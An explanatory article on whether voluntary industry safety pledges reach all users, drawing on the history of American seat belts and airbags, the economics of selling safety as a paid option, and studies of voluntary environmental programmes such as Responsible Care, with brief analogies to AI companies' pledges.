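# Do voluntary industry safety commitments spread protections to all AI users?

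## What it means for a safety feature to reach everyone

A voluntary safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by companies to take a safety step that no law requires. Chemical manufacturers have made such promises about pollution and accidents, carmakers about airbags and automatic brakes, and AI companies about how they test their models and protect their users. A pledge can spare a government the work of writing and enforcing a rule, but it does not settle whether the protection reaches everyone who uses the product or mostly those who buy the better version.

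Cars offer an unusually good record for studying that question. Carmakers have added safety features one by one over about seventy years, and researchers can count which cars had each feature, find what it cost in old price lists, and date the laws that covered it. Some features began as paid extras, some spread under a pledge, and others spread only after a law required them. Researchers can compare these routes for cars, but not yet for AI, where pledges are only a few years old. The parallel is imperfect because every airbag costs its maker money, while copying software to one more user costs almost nothing, but this difference matters less than one might expect.

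Arguments about pledges tend to conflate three questions: whether the companies did what they promised, whether they would have done it anyway, and whether the protection reached everyone. A yes to one doesn't answer the others. Companies can keep a promise to do what they had already planned, or one that never covered many of the people at risk. For example, the 2016 pledge on automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough, did not help owners of ten-year-old cars.

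A mandate is a legal rule that every product of a given kind must meet. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the mandates for vehicles, called Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, crash-tests and rates cars but has no power to order changes. In the car trade, "standard" also describes equipment that comes with every version of a model at no extra charge, including the base version, which is the cheapest and has no options. Optional equipment costs extra or comes only with a more expensive version. Tiering by price means selling a protection only with more expensive versions, so that people who pay less go without it. An AI company can do the same with its free, paid and business plans.

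### Four ways to miss people

Some companies may never adopt a safety feature. Others adopt it but leave it off certain models, or off the base version of every model. Quality also varies, and a braking system that works in daylight town traffic but does little on a dark road looks the same on an equipment list as a good one. People also keep using old products, so a feature's new-car share (its share of newly built cars) can be 100% while its fleet share (its share of all cars on the road) is still small.

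These losses compound. Suppose that companies selling 90 of every 100 new cars adopt a feature, that they put it on 80% of the cars they sell, and that it works well in three quarters of those. Then 54 of every 100 new cars have a version that works well. If new cars replace a fifteenth of the fleet each year, then after five years a third of the cars on the road are new enough to have the feature, but only 18 in 100 have a version that works well. The industry could still truthfully report that companies selling 90% of new cars had adopted the feature.

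Each loss has a different remedy. More signatures help only with the companies that stayed out. A promise to make the feature standard equipment would put it in the base version, and a performance test addresses weak designs. For old cars, the main options are to wait for them to be replaced or to pay to add the equipment.

### Why a company sells safety as an extra

A company can earn more by selling a feature as an option than by making it standard, even when every buyer values the feature above its cost. Its absence from the base version therefore need not reflect stinginess or weak demand. Suppose a carmaker has 100 buyers, of whom 30 would pay $600 for a feature and 70 would pay $150, and the feature costs $100 to fit. Selling it as a $600 option earns the carmaker 30 × $500, or $15,000. If the carmaker fits it to every car, it can raise the price by at most $150 without losing the 70,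 so it earns 100 × $50, or $5,000.

Cheaper technology does not fix this. If the feature costs $20 per car, the carmaker earns $17,400 by selling it as an option and $13,000 by fitting it to every car. Extending the feature to the other 70 buyers brings in $10,500 from them but forces a price cut of $450 for each of the 30 keen ones, a loss of $13,500. That leaves the carmaker $3,000 worse off even if the feature is free to make, so it would still prefer the option. Fitting the feature to every car can pay better if building two versions of the car is expensive enough. With the feature at $20, that expense would have to exceed $4,400.

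A safety rating can also lead the carmaker to make the feature standard. Suppose a good rating adds $150 to what every buyer will pay, and the rating body gives it only to cars with the feature as standard equipment. The carmaker can now charge $300 more for each car and earns $20,000, even at the original cost of $100. Any rating worth more than $100 a car would be enough. But the rating has this effect only because it requires the feature to be standard, as the last row below shows.

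| Case | Profit as a $600 option | Profit on all 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Costs $100 to fit | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Costs $20 to fit | $17,400 | $13,000 |
| Costs $100; rating rewards standard equipment only | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Costs $100; rating also rewards models that merely offer the option | $30,000 | $20,000 |

The general theory comes from *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978), which models a single seller whose buyers differ in how much they would pay for each extra unit of quality. The seller knows how many buyers of each kind there are but cannot tell them apart, so it offers a menu of qualities and prices and lets them choose. (A seller that could tell them apart would fit the feature to every car and charge $600 to some buyers and $150 to others.) If the seller offers the less keen buyers something good at a low price, the keen ones will buy that instead.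 So it gives the cheap version less quality than the less keen buyers would pay for, which lets it charge more for the good version.

With two kinds of buyer, the seller stops improving the cheap version where

C′(q) = θ₁ − (n₂/n₁)(θ₂ − θ₁).

C′(q) is the cost of one more unit of quality, θ₁ and θ₂ are what the less keen and the keen buyers would pay for that unit, and n₁ and n₂ are how many of each there are. In a competitive market the last term would vanish, and the less keen buyers would get every improvement worth its cost to them. With the carmaker's figures, the right-hand side is 150 − (30/70) × 450, or about −$43, which is why no cost is low enough. Keen buyers get the same quality as they would under competition but pay more for it. In one case Mussa and Rosen worked through, where tastes are spread evenly from zero upwards, the monopolist serves half the buyers a competitive market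 would serve.

This is a theoretical model, not based on measurements of an actual market, and it assumes a seller with some power over price. If rivals drove the price of the feature down to its $100 cost, all 100 buyers in the example would take it. Carmakers fall somewhere between these two cases, so the model is better at explaining why tiering is tempting than at predicting how much of it there will be. Mussa and Rosen expected similar conclusions if the differences between buyers came from income, which matters for safety because the 70 "less keen" buyers may simply be poorer.

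Some sellers go further and spend money to make the cheap version worse. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) collects cases of this. The best known is a 1990 IBM laser printer, whose cheaper model ran at half the speed of the more expensive one because IBM had added chips to slow it down (University of Groningen, *Damaged goods*, 2017). *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) adds a DVD player that could play European discs, but the plastic cover on its remote control hid the necessary button, so owners cut a hole in the cover.

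McAfee also worked out when selling both versions is profitable, assuming that each costs the same amount c to make. If a buyer would pay v for the full version and λ(v) for the reduced one, the condition is that (λ(v) − c)/(v − c) falls as v rises, around the price the seller would charge for the full version alone. The reduced version has to keep most of its value for the buyers who value the product least and lose much of it for those who value it most. If it is worth 80% of the full version to everybody, selling both is not profitable. Safety equipment fits the profitable pattern rather well. A car without a side airbag still gets everyone to work, and the buyers who mind its absence are the ones who would have paid most for the airbag.

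Tiering has a respectable defence. Deneckere and McAfee showed that selling a reduced version can leave the seller and all buyers better off, because it can bring in people who would otherwise have bought nothing. Even in the carmaker's case, the 70 buyers have no complaint by their own reckoning, since at $150 they would have paid exactly what the feature was worth to them. Tiering loses $50 of value on each of their cars, or $3,500 in all, which is a fairly minor waste if $150 is the right figure for what the feature does.

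For safety features, $150 is often the wrong figure because part of the benefit can go to people other than the buyer. Automatic brakes also protect pedestrians and the driver in front, who don't pay for them. Suppose each buyer values the brakes at $60, other road users gain $80, and the brakes cost $100. They are worth fitting because the total benefit is $140, but nobody buys them, even from a carmaker that sells them at cost. Competition therefore doesn't solve this problem, although it does end the monopolist's tiering.

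Buyers may also misjudge what they are getting. Few people can tell a good airbag from a bad one, and most will never learn which they bought. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a monopolist whose customers cannot see how clean its product is. If the firm deals with customers only once, quality can stay low because the firm gains nothing by raising it, but repeated dealings may make it worthwhile to build a reputation. A crash-test rating gives firms a similar incentive more quickly, because buyers can compare the safety of cars before choosing one.

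### Why companies promise anything

A mandate would cost the carmaker in the example $10,000, taking it from $15,000 to $5,000. That loss is enough reason to fight the rule, even though all its customers want the feature. A pledge to make the feature standard would cost the same amount, so a company needs some motive to offer one.

The obvious motive for a voluntary commitment is to avoid legislation. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, asked whether such agreements are good or bad for the environment, and their companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), models the threat of legislation. In the model, a regulator and a polluter negotiate, knowing that legislation may follow if they fail to agree. With one firm, an agreement that suits both sides always exists. The firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when legislation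 is more likely, and a high enough probability can produce the ideal level, though it may not.

If the carmaker sees a 40% chance of a mandate that would cost it $10,000, it expects to lose $4,000 and will accept a pledge that costs up to that much. It will turn down a promise to equip every car, which would cost the full $10,000. But suppose the chance of a mandate rises to 80%, and the mandate would also bring $2,500 of testing and paperwork that a pledge avoids. The expected loss is then $10,000, and the full promise becomes acceptable. On this reasoning, a weak threat of regulation leads to a weak pledge, which the company may then keep in full.

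Voluntary agreements are harder to reach with several firms, because a law would apply to all of them and each would prefer that the others do the work of preventing it. Segerson and Miceli found that this free riding can stop an agreement from forming. Dawson and Segerson (2000) were more hopeful in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*. They modelled an industry that must meet a joint emissions target or face a tax, and found that a sub-group of firms still has reason to take part. That may be good enough for pollution, where the total matters more than which factories make the cuts. But if only half the carmakers fit airbags, customers of the other half have none, however well the industry does on average. Much of the research on pledges concerns pollution, and it applies to cars and AI only after correcting for this difference.

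Reputation is the other motive. Nash, writing for the US National Academies, observed that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, people blamed chemical companies in general. The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme had six codes with over 100 management practices, but they set no emissions targets, and members assessed their own performance.

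King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether a voluntary chemical industry program reduced its members' pollution. The association running the program had not expelled anyone for falling short. King and Lenox used the toxic releases that 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the US government from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. They then compared each facility's releases with the level predicted from its size and line of business. Firms that joined the program were already dirtier than their peers. After joining, they improved no faster than firms outside it, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms or facilities, so the safer reading is that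 membership had no measurable benefit, rather than that it did harm.

Over the same decade the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, but the comparison with non-members undermines the credit that a simple before-and-after count would give Responsible Care. That comparison is imperfect, because members may have reported their releases more carefully and so looked dirtier relative to non-members than they were. Non-members also cut emissions faster after 1990, and King and Lenox raise the possibility that the programme itself caused this by drawing critics' attention to the firms that had stayed out, in which case it worked mainly on companies that never joined.

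Later studies of the programme had mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Their *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A different method, which matches members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants. A plausible explanation for pollution rising while accidents fell is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while slow releases of toxic chemicals mostly harm the neighbours, so firms may have followed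 the parts of the code that benefited them.

Morling (2015), in *Voluntary approaches to policy making aren't working*, reports "consistently poor results" from a review of more than 150 voluntary schemes, though both the review and the article come from the RSPB, a British conservation charity that campaigns on environmental policy. Segerson (2013), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection and Resource Management*, concluded from the economic literature that such schemes can work in some settings if they are carefully designed, but probably won't otherwise. In *When Is Reliance on Voluntary Approaches in Agriculture Likely to Be Effective?* (2013), she wrote that schemes in farming need enough market demand, substantial public money, or the political will to regulate if the voluntary approach fails.

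The usual counterexample is American nuclear power, whose operators set up their own safety institute. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry had advantages that chemical makers lacked: fewer companies, less competition on price, and a federal regulator that could step in. The institute once gave its assessment of a plant to that regulator, which inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Responsible Care eventually moved some way in the same direction, requiring every participant from 2005 to obtain certification from an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

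## Seat belts: from paid option to standard equipment, 1955 to 1968

Front seat belts became standard equipment on American cars before any federal rule required them. Carmakers began selling belts as options in 1955 and 1956, fitted them to the front seats of almost every new car by 1965, and had to fit them at every seat from 1 January 1968. Many states had passed their own seat belt laws by the time carmakers made front belts standard, so the change was not clearly a success for voluntary action.

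Nash Motors put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that owners had used only 1,000 of them, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for NHTSA. By 1955 the case for belts was much stronger. Crash researchers at Cornell University had found that people thrown out of a car were more than twice as likely to suffer a significant injury, although many drivers believed that ejection would save them. Ford compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 similar cars without them and found about 60% fewer injuries in the cars with belts. The sample was small, but the result agreed with the research on aircraft crashes.

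The carmakers disagreed about whether to offer seat belts. In 1955, a committee of their trade association, led by General Motors' safety engineer, concluded that belts were "not essential for safe driving" and that companies could not yet justify even offering them as an option. Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, and the association never published it.

### What Ford charged, and who paid

Ford promoted the safety of its 1956 models under the name Lifeguard. Every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches, a steering wheel designed to give way in a crash, and a mirror less likely to scatter glass. Seat belts and a padded dashboard cost extra.

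Some sources price Ford's belts at $5 and others at $9 because a single belt cost $5, the same as an automatic cigarette lighter, and a pair cost $9. The dealers' price lists in Gardiner's *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives* show padding at $18 and padding with two front belts at $27. The prices in Ronan ($16 and $25) also differ by $9, and a museum's catalogue entry for the original brochure, The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, has the same figure. Ronan elsewhere puts an installed pair at about $30, which is hard to reconcile with these prices unless it includes the padding. At $9, the belts added about a third of 1% to the price of a $2,585 Fairlane Victoria.

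Ford made seat belts optional because it doubted that people wanted them. It supplied the belts at cost, so it did not earn the mark-up that usually makes paid options attractive to companies. Each belt cost about $5, and putting five in each of the 1.5 million cars Ford expected to sell would have cost $37.5 million.

Ford announced that one in seven of its customers (14%) had ordered belts, while another count in Ronan puts the share at 11.2%, or roughly 165,000 cars. Smaller shares of Ford's customers had ordered power steering in its first year (4%) and tinted glass (6%). Across the whole industry, the share ordering belts was probably 5% to 7%. The sales figures probably understate demand because Ford ran short of belts. Its suppliers had been making about 50 buckles a month for aircraft, and Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day.

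The industry nevertheless concluded from 1956 that safety doesn't sell. Chevrolet pulled ahead of Ford around the end of 1955, and in late January 1956 Ford's managers told their publicists to play safety down. Ralph Nader, the safety campaigner, blamed pressure from General Motors, whose executives feared that talk of crashes would put people off driving.

Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while General Motors stayed at 50.8%, so market shares do not support the idea that the campaign drove buyers away. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5%, slightly less than the industry's 26.6%. Ronan concludes from these figures and the belt orders that safety does sell, but that is too strong a claim about car sales. Ford had raised its advertising budget by 30% and was selling a barely changed car against a restyled Chevrolet, so the effect of the safety theme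 is impossible to isolate.

Car historians are more skeptical of the campaign. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, finds little evidence that it hurt sales but suggests that most buyers ignored it. Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* maintains that promoting safety did not boost sales. The favorable and skeptical accounts can both be right, because belts sold well for a new accessory even though at least six in seven Ford buyers went without them.

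People who did buy belts could not be sure of getting good ones. In 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested the strength of 39 brands, and 26 failed. The failures included belts that carmakers sold as options on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards. The carmakers' trade association had helped block an earlier effort to write a national belt standard, arguing that it would duplicate work by the Society of Automotive Engineers.

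### How voluntary was the move to standard belts?

In 1961 Wisconsin required lap belts at the two outer front seats of every new car sold there. New York required only anchorages, the reinforced points to which an owner could attach belts. This still made belts easier to add, because fitting them to a car without anchorages meant paying a mechanic for about two hours of drilling and bolting through the floor. By 1964 about half the states had one of these two kinds of law, according to Kahane's 2015 study for NHTSA, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*.

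Demand was rising too. Time reported in early 1963 that belt sales had tripled since 1960, to $63 million a year, and were now running at twice that rate. Every carmaker offered belts as an option, at prices from $16.80 on a Ford to $21.50 on a Cadillac. Some filling stations sold and installed them for $5.95 each. The carmakers' prices were probably for a pair, in which case they charged well over the $11.90 that two belts cost at those filling stations. Even after this growth, only 8 million of the 65.5 million cars on the road, or 12%, had belts.

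Studebaker then became the first of the surviving American carmakers to make belts standard. The others followed within about two years.

| Date | What the carmakers did | Laws at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–56 | Ford, Chrysler and then General Motors sold belts as options | Bills before the US Senate and several state legislatures |
| Early 1963 | Studebaker made belts standard | Belts mandatory in six states and Washington, DC; bills pending in 30 more states |
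| 1964–65 | The other American makers finished fitting front belts to all new cars | Laws on belts or anchorages in about half the states |
| January 1968 | All makers had to fit belts at every seat | First federal standard |

Studebaker made belts standard before most states had passed seat belt laws, but it could see that more laws were coming. Once laws covered much of the market, larger companies had less reason to build separate cars without belts for the remaining states, especially as more customers were asking for belts. The historical record doesn't show how much laws and demand each contributed, but the change was not purely voluntary. It fits the theory that companies offer more when they think legislation is likely. Robert McNamara, the Ford executive behind Lifeguard, had warned colleagues in the 1950s that the government would intervene if the industry did nothing.

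Federal purchasing requirements came too late to explain why front seat belts became standard equipment. The US Forest Service put belts in some of its vehicles as early as 1954, and in 1955 a military medical board recommended them for all military vehicles. But Congress did not order general safety requirements for government cars until August 1964, and these first applied to 1967 models.

### The seats that came later

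The front seats were only part of the car. Kahane estimated the share of new cars with belts at each position, by model year:

| Seat | 1962 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer front | 50% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outer rear | 20% | 40% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Centre front | 18% | 36% | 45% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Centre rear | 16% | 32% | 40% | 48% | 75% | 100% |

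The earlier figures rise so evenly that they are probably interpolations, but it is clear enough that front belts came before rear ones. When all new cars had front belts, half still had none for the outer rear passengers. Carmakers closed most of that gap in the 1966 and 1967 model years, as Congress passed the law that created federal vehicle standards and NHTSA's predecessor began to write them.

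Regulators proposed the belt standard, FMVSS 208, in December 1966, and it took effect on 1 January 1968. It required lap belts at every seat in passenger cars. It also required shoulder belts at the outer front seats if a test dummy wearing only a lap belt could reach the top of the windscreen frame. Most new cars received these shoulder belts. The rule did not cover light trucks and vans until July 1971, though most already had lap belts.

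Even with a belt at every seat, protection varied with the type of belt and where a person sat. Kahane reports that lap belts cut the risk of death for people in the front of a car by 27%, compared with 45% for three-point belts, which hold the hips and chest with a single strap. In the rear, lap belts reduced deaths by 32% overall but had no net benefit in frontal crashes, because passengers folded over the strap and suffered abdominal injuries. In the 1987 model year, more than 90% of new vehicles still had only lap belts at the outer rear seats. A federal rule required three-point belts in those seats in cars from December 1989.

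Volvo made a better design, engineer Nils Bohlin's three-point belt, standard in front seats in Sweden in 1959 and in the United States in 1963. It held a patent but let other carmakers use the design for free. Few adopted it quickly, and in model year 1967 fewer than 1% of new cars in the United States had three-point front belts. Volkswagen made them standard in 1968, but American carmakers fitted separate lap and shoulder belts, and only 15% to 25% of people who wore the lap belt also wore the shoulder belt.

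Three-point front belts reached practically all new American cars in model year 1974, when a federal rule required them. Some of the delay was technical, since a shoulder belt is tiresome without a retractor that lets the wearer lean forward and locks in a crash. But other companies delayed even though Volvo had removed the cost of a licence, so that cost was evidently not their main obstacle.

### How NHTSA estimates the lives saved

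Kahane estimated that seat belts saved 329,715 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012, more than half of the 613,501 saved by all the vehicle safety equipment in the study. Nobody can identify these survivors individually, so the estimate works backwards from people who died.

NHTSA measures how well seat belts work by comparing the driver and front passenger in the same crash. Comparing the death rates of belted and unbelted people would overstate the benefit, because people who buckle up also tend to drive more carefully. In cars built from 1956 to 1973, when neither the driver nor the front passenger wore a belt, 18,990 drivers and 20,707 passengers died, a ratio of 0.917. When the driver wore a lap belt and the passenger wore no belt, 177 drivers and 274 passengers died, a ratio of 0.646. The belt therefore reduced the driver's risk of death by 1 − 0.646/0.917, or 30%. Three similar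 comparisons bring the average reduction for front seats to 27%.

The second step uses these percentages to add back the deaths that did not happen. If equipment reduces deaths by a fraction *e*, then

deaths without it = deaths with it ÷ (1 − *e*).

Suppose 381 belted drivers die in frontal collisions in cars with airbags and energy-absorbing steering columns, which yield when the driver hits them. Airbags reduce such deaths by 25.3%, so without airbags there would have been 510. Belts reduce deaths by 42%, so without belts or airbags there would have been 879. Removing the steering columns, which reduce deaths by 12.1%, brings the total to 1,000. The model's estimate is therefore that airbags saved 129 lives, belts 369 and steering columns 121. The model repeats this calculation for different crashes, seats and vehicles, using the national record of fatal crashes.

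The totals are best read as rough estimates of scale. The number of lives credited to each safety technology depends on the order in which the technologies are removed from the calculation. This method credits belts with saving 15,485 lives in 2012. NHTSA's official figure, 12,174, estimates how many more people would have died if people had stopped wearing belts and nothing else had changed. In a shorter paper of the same title, Kahane calls inferring unseen survivors from recorded deaths a "leap of faith" and points out that without safer cars the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits.

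Kahane also separates lives saved in cars built before the federal rule from those saved in later cars. Lap belts saved 2,367 people in the outer front seats of the earlier cars and 1,988 in the later ones. In the outer rear seats, they saved 62 and 1,357. The study labels the earlier group "voluntary" even where a state law had required the belts, so the front-seat figure overstates what carmakers did freely. The front-seat counts also leave out people who wore both belts in cars built from 1968 to 1973, who are counted under lap-and-shoulder belts instead. Front lap belts account for only 4,356 of the 187,442 car occupants saved by belts. Most of the benefit came from three-point belts and from persuading people to wear them.

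### Having a belt and wearing it

For years after 1968, most Americans did not wear their seat belts. Kahane's lap-belt analysis covered 34,889 fatal crashes between 1975 and 1985 involving older cars with a driver and a front passenger. In 97% of them, neither person was wearing a belt. That figure overstates non-use in ordinary traffic, because unbelted people are more likely to die and some of the cars predated standard belts. But estimates of lives saved also suggest that few people wore belts. In 1978, ten years after cars were required to have belts at every seat, belts and child seats together saved about 820 lives, while energy-absorbing steering columns, which work without any action by the driver, saved 1,262.

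Regulators first tried to increase seat belt use with more equipment. From 1972 a warning sounded if people in the front left their lap belts undone, and from September 1973 new cars with ordinary belts would not start until the front occupants had buckled up. NHTSA withdrew the second requirement in October 1974. Public campaigns during this period also urged people to buckle up, and The Henry Ford's *Buckling Up* includes a 1974 Ohio licence plate with that message.

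Laws requiring people to wear belts worked much better. Most states passed them in the mid-to-late 1980s, and the number of lives saved each year by belts and child seats rose from about 1,280 in 1984 to 6,200 in 1988. New equipment cannot explain much of this sudden jump, since cars had come with three-point front belts for a decade. Carmakers began fitting many cars with self-fastening belts, an alternative to airbags, only in model year 1987, so most cars on the road still lacked them in 1988. Kahane puts belt use at less than 60% in 1984 and 86% in 2012, though crash records suggest the 1984 figure was well below 60%. Rear passengers were slower to change. About 99% of adults in the back seat went unbelted in the 1970s, and about 25% still did in 2012.

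## Front airbags: an option few bought and a long fight over a rule

Most Americans in the 1970s did not wear seat belts, so regulators wanted equipment that would protect people without their having to do anything. They called such equipment passive restraints, and there were two kinds. An airbag inflates when sensors detect a severe frontal crash, filling in about a twentieth of a second, before the occupant reaches it. An automatic belt moves into place when the door shuts or the driver turns on the ignition.

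General Motors sold airbags to the public as a paid option. In the 1974 and 1975 model years, customers bought 10,281 full-size Buicks, Cadillacs and Oldsmobiles with airbags for both front seats, according to Kahane. People buying smaller cars could not get airbags. A GM vice-president told a Senate committee in 1974 that the airbag option would cost about $200, according to a New York Times report quoted by MotorBiscuit.

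In 1970 GM told regulators that it would introduce airbags as an option and then make them standard on all its cars by 1975. *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a 1982 paper from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that in 1973 GM cut its target for the 1974 and 1975 models from 1 million cars to 150,000, blaming problems with tooling and the way the government set standards. GM sold about 7% of those 150,000 and dropped the option in 1976.

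GM blamed a lack of demand, but its officials later acknowledged that the company had failed to promote the technology. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983) drew on GM's documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. It concluded that sellers would first have to calm the fears and doubts that let people dismiss airbags as poor value. Low demand and weak promotion probably both hurt sales, since people rarely pay $200 for an unfamiliar device that nobody promotes. But GM made its biggest cut when the option had little or no sales record, so weak sales can't explain that decision.

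### A rule that kept moving

The campaign to add passive restraints to FMVSS 208, at first only a seat belt rule, took up most of two decades, and White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court's opinion on the dispute, counted about 60 official notices along the way. These were the main turns:

| Year | Federal decision | Deadline for new cars |
|---|---|---|
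| 1969 | Proposal to require inflatable restraints | January 1972 |
| 1972 | Rule requiring passive restraints in front seats | August 1975, later August 1976 |
| 1976 | Requirement suspended | None |
| 1977 | New rule, with a choice of airbags or automatic belts | Model years 1982 to 1984, largest cars first |
| 1981 | One-year delay, then withdrawal | None |
| 1984 | New rule, with the same choice | Model years 1987 to 1990 |
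| 1991 | Act of Congress requiring airbags | September 1997 |

The 1976 suspension led to a voluntary airbag trial, which NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) describes. William Coleman, the transportation secretary, found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but negotiated a trial because he expected the public to resist them, as it had resisted cars that would not start until people buckled up. In January 1977 GM pledged to build 300,000 cars with airbags, Ford 140,000 and Mercedes-Benz 900. Airbags were expected to cost $100 for two or $50 for the driver's alone, and three insurers promised buyers of the cars 30% off medical coverage.

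The agreement covered more than 40 times as many airbag cars as GM had sold, but it released the companies if the government imposed a mandate. Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, imposed one within months, though he asked the companies to continue the trial anyway. Volkswagen kept selling automatic belts and GM offered some on its small Chevette, but no company sold the promised airbags. The carmakers had not broken their promise, because the mandate released them from it. They had offered the trial as a substitute for a rule and lost interest once Adams issued one.

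They then scaled back their plans for meeting the rule. According to Nader's *Is GM Full of Hot Air?*, a hostile but contemporary account, GM's president told the transportation secretary one November that the company would put airbags in its large 1982 cars, then telephoned to say that it would not. *The Bag and the Belt* found that carmakers consistently offered passive restraints when the government proposed a rule and cut back their plans when the rule was delayed. The economic theory of pledges predicts this pattern. A more sympathetic explanation is that a company has good reason not to buy tooling for a requirement that may disappear.

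### The State Farm decision

NHTSA withdrew the rule in October 1981, before any car had to comply. It had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. By 1981, carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, most of which owners could detach permanently. NHTSA decided it could not count on even a 5-percentage-point rise in belt use, and that such an uncertain benefit did not justify a cost of about $1 billion.

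Insurers led by State Farm challenged the withdrawal, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court found it "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision that lacks a reasoned basis. All nine justices faulted NHTSA for not considering an airbag requirement. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have stopped accepting them and required airbags, which it still considered effective, but its explanation did not discuss that option. Justice White wrote that an agency that reverses course must provide a reasoned analysis, whether it is adding regulation or removing it.

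The Court split five to four on automatic belts. The majority thought NHTSA had dismissed them too quickly, because a person who reconnects an automatic belt once will go on using it until someone disconnects it again, so habit would favour wearing it. The dissenters found NHTSA's doubts reasonable, since the surveys showing high use covered people who had chosen to buy cars with these belts. The Court sent the question back to NHTSA to reconsider and did not order carmakers to install airbags.

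Later evidence partly supported each side. Kahane reports that when IIHS inspected parked cars in 1987, owners had unbuckled more than 99% of the three-point automatic belts, leaving them to work like ordinary belts, as NHTSA had feared. But more than 95% of the two-point belts, which have only a diagonal strap, were still connected. These belts reduced deaths by only 32%, compared with 45% for ordinary three-point belts, probably in part because many people did not fasten the separate lap belt.

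### The 1984 compromise

In July 1984, the Department of Transportation issued a new rule requiring each carmaker to put passive restraints in 10% of its cars in model year 1987, 25% in 1988, 40% in 1989, and all of them from September 1989. Carmakers could still choose between airbags and automatic belts. To encourage airbags, the department counted each car with a non-belt system as one and a half cars. Regulators also let cars with a driver's airbag keep an ordinary belt on the passenger's side until the end of August 1993.

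These incentives had to offset a large difference in price. NHTSA estimated that automatic belts would add $40 to the price of a car, a driver's airbag $220 and a pair of airbags $320. Including extra fuel, the pair would cost $364 over the car's life and save the owner only $76 to $158 in insurance. A buyer who considered only those savings would refuse airbags. But NHTSA expected airbags to save 3,780 to 8,630 lives a year nationwide, even if nobody wore a lap belt. It expected automatic belts to save 520 to 980 if 20% of people used them and 5,030 to 7,510 if 70% did.

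The rule also had an escape clause that would end the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws making people wear seat belts. This gave carmakers a reason to support such laws. Many of the laws that states passed did not meet the rule's conditions, and the requirement went ahead. Driver airbags saved an estimated eight people in 1989, while the state laws sharply raised belt use. The clause may have done more good in the 1980s than airbags did if it helped bring about those laws, but it is unclear how many would have passed without it.

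### How airbags reached every new car

Expensive cars got airbags first. Mercedes-Benz began selling driver airbags in some American models around model year 1985 and made them standard on all its cars in 1986. Porsche offered airbags for both front seats from 1987 and made them standard in 1990. The government also bought 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver airbags. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) describes the plan to buy such cars for federal motor pools.

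Chrysler brought airbags to ordinary buyers. In mid-1988 it committed itself to replacing automatic belts with airbags over the next few years, making the driver's airbag standard equipment. By 1990 or 1991 every American carmaker had standard driver airbags on some of its best-selling models. Kahane gives these shares of new vehicles with airbags:

| Model year | Cars, driver | Cars, passenger | Light trucks and vans, driver | Light trucks and vans, passenger |
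|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1989 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1990 | 26% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1991 | 33% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1992 | 51% | 4% | 13% | 0% |
| 1993 | 63% | 12% | 19% | 0% |
| 1994 | 84% | 55% | 32% | 8% |
| 1995 | 100% | 89% | 83% | 15% |
| 1996 | 100% | 93% | 97% | 41% |
| 1997 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 72% |
| 1998 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rule explains much of the timing, since demand is unlikely to have surged by chance at each deadline. Driver airbags rose from 3% to 26% of new cars in model year 1990, the first year in which every car needed a passive restraint. Passenger airbags rose from 12% to 55% in 1994, just after the passenger-side exemption ended. In light trucks and vans, driver airbags rose from 32% to 83% in 1995, when the requirement began to apply to those vehicles.

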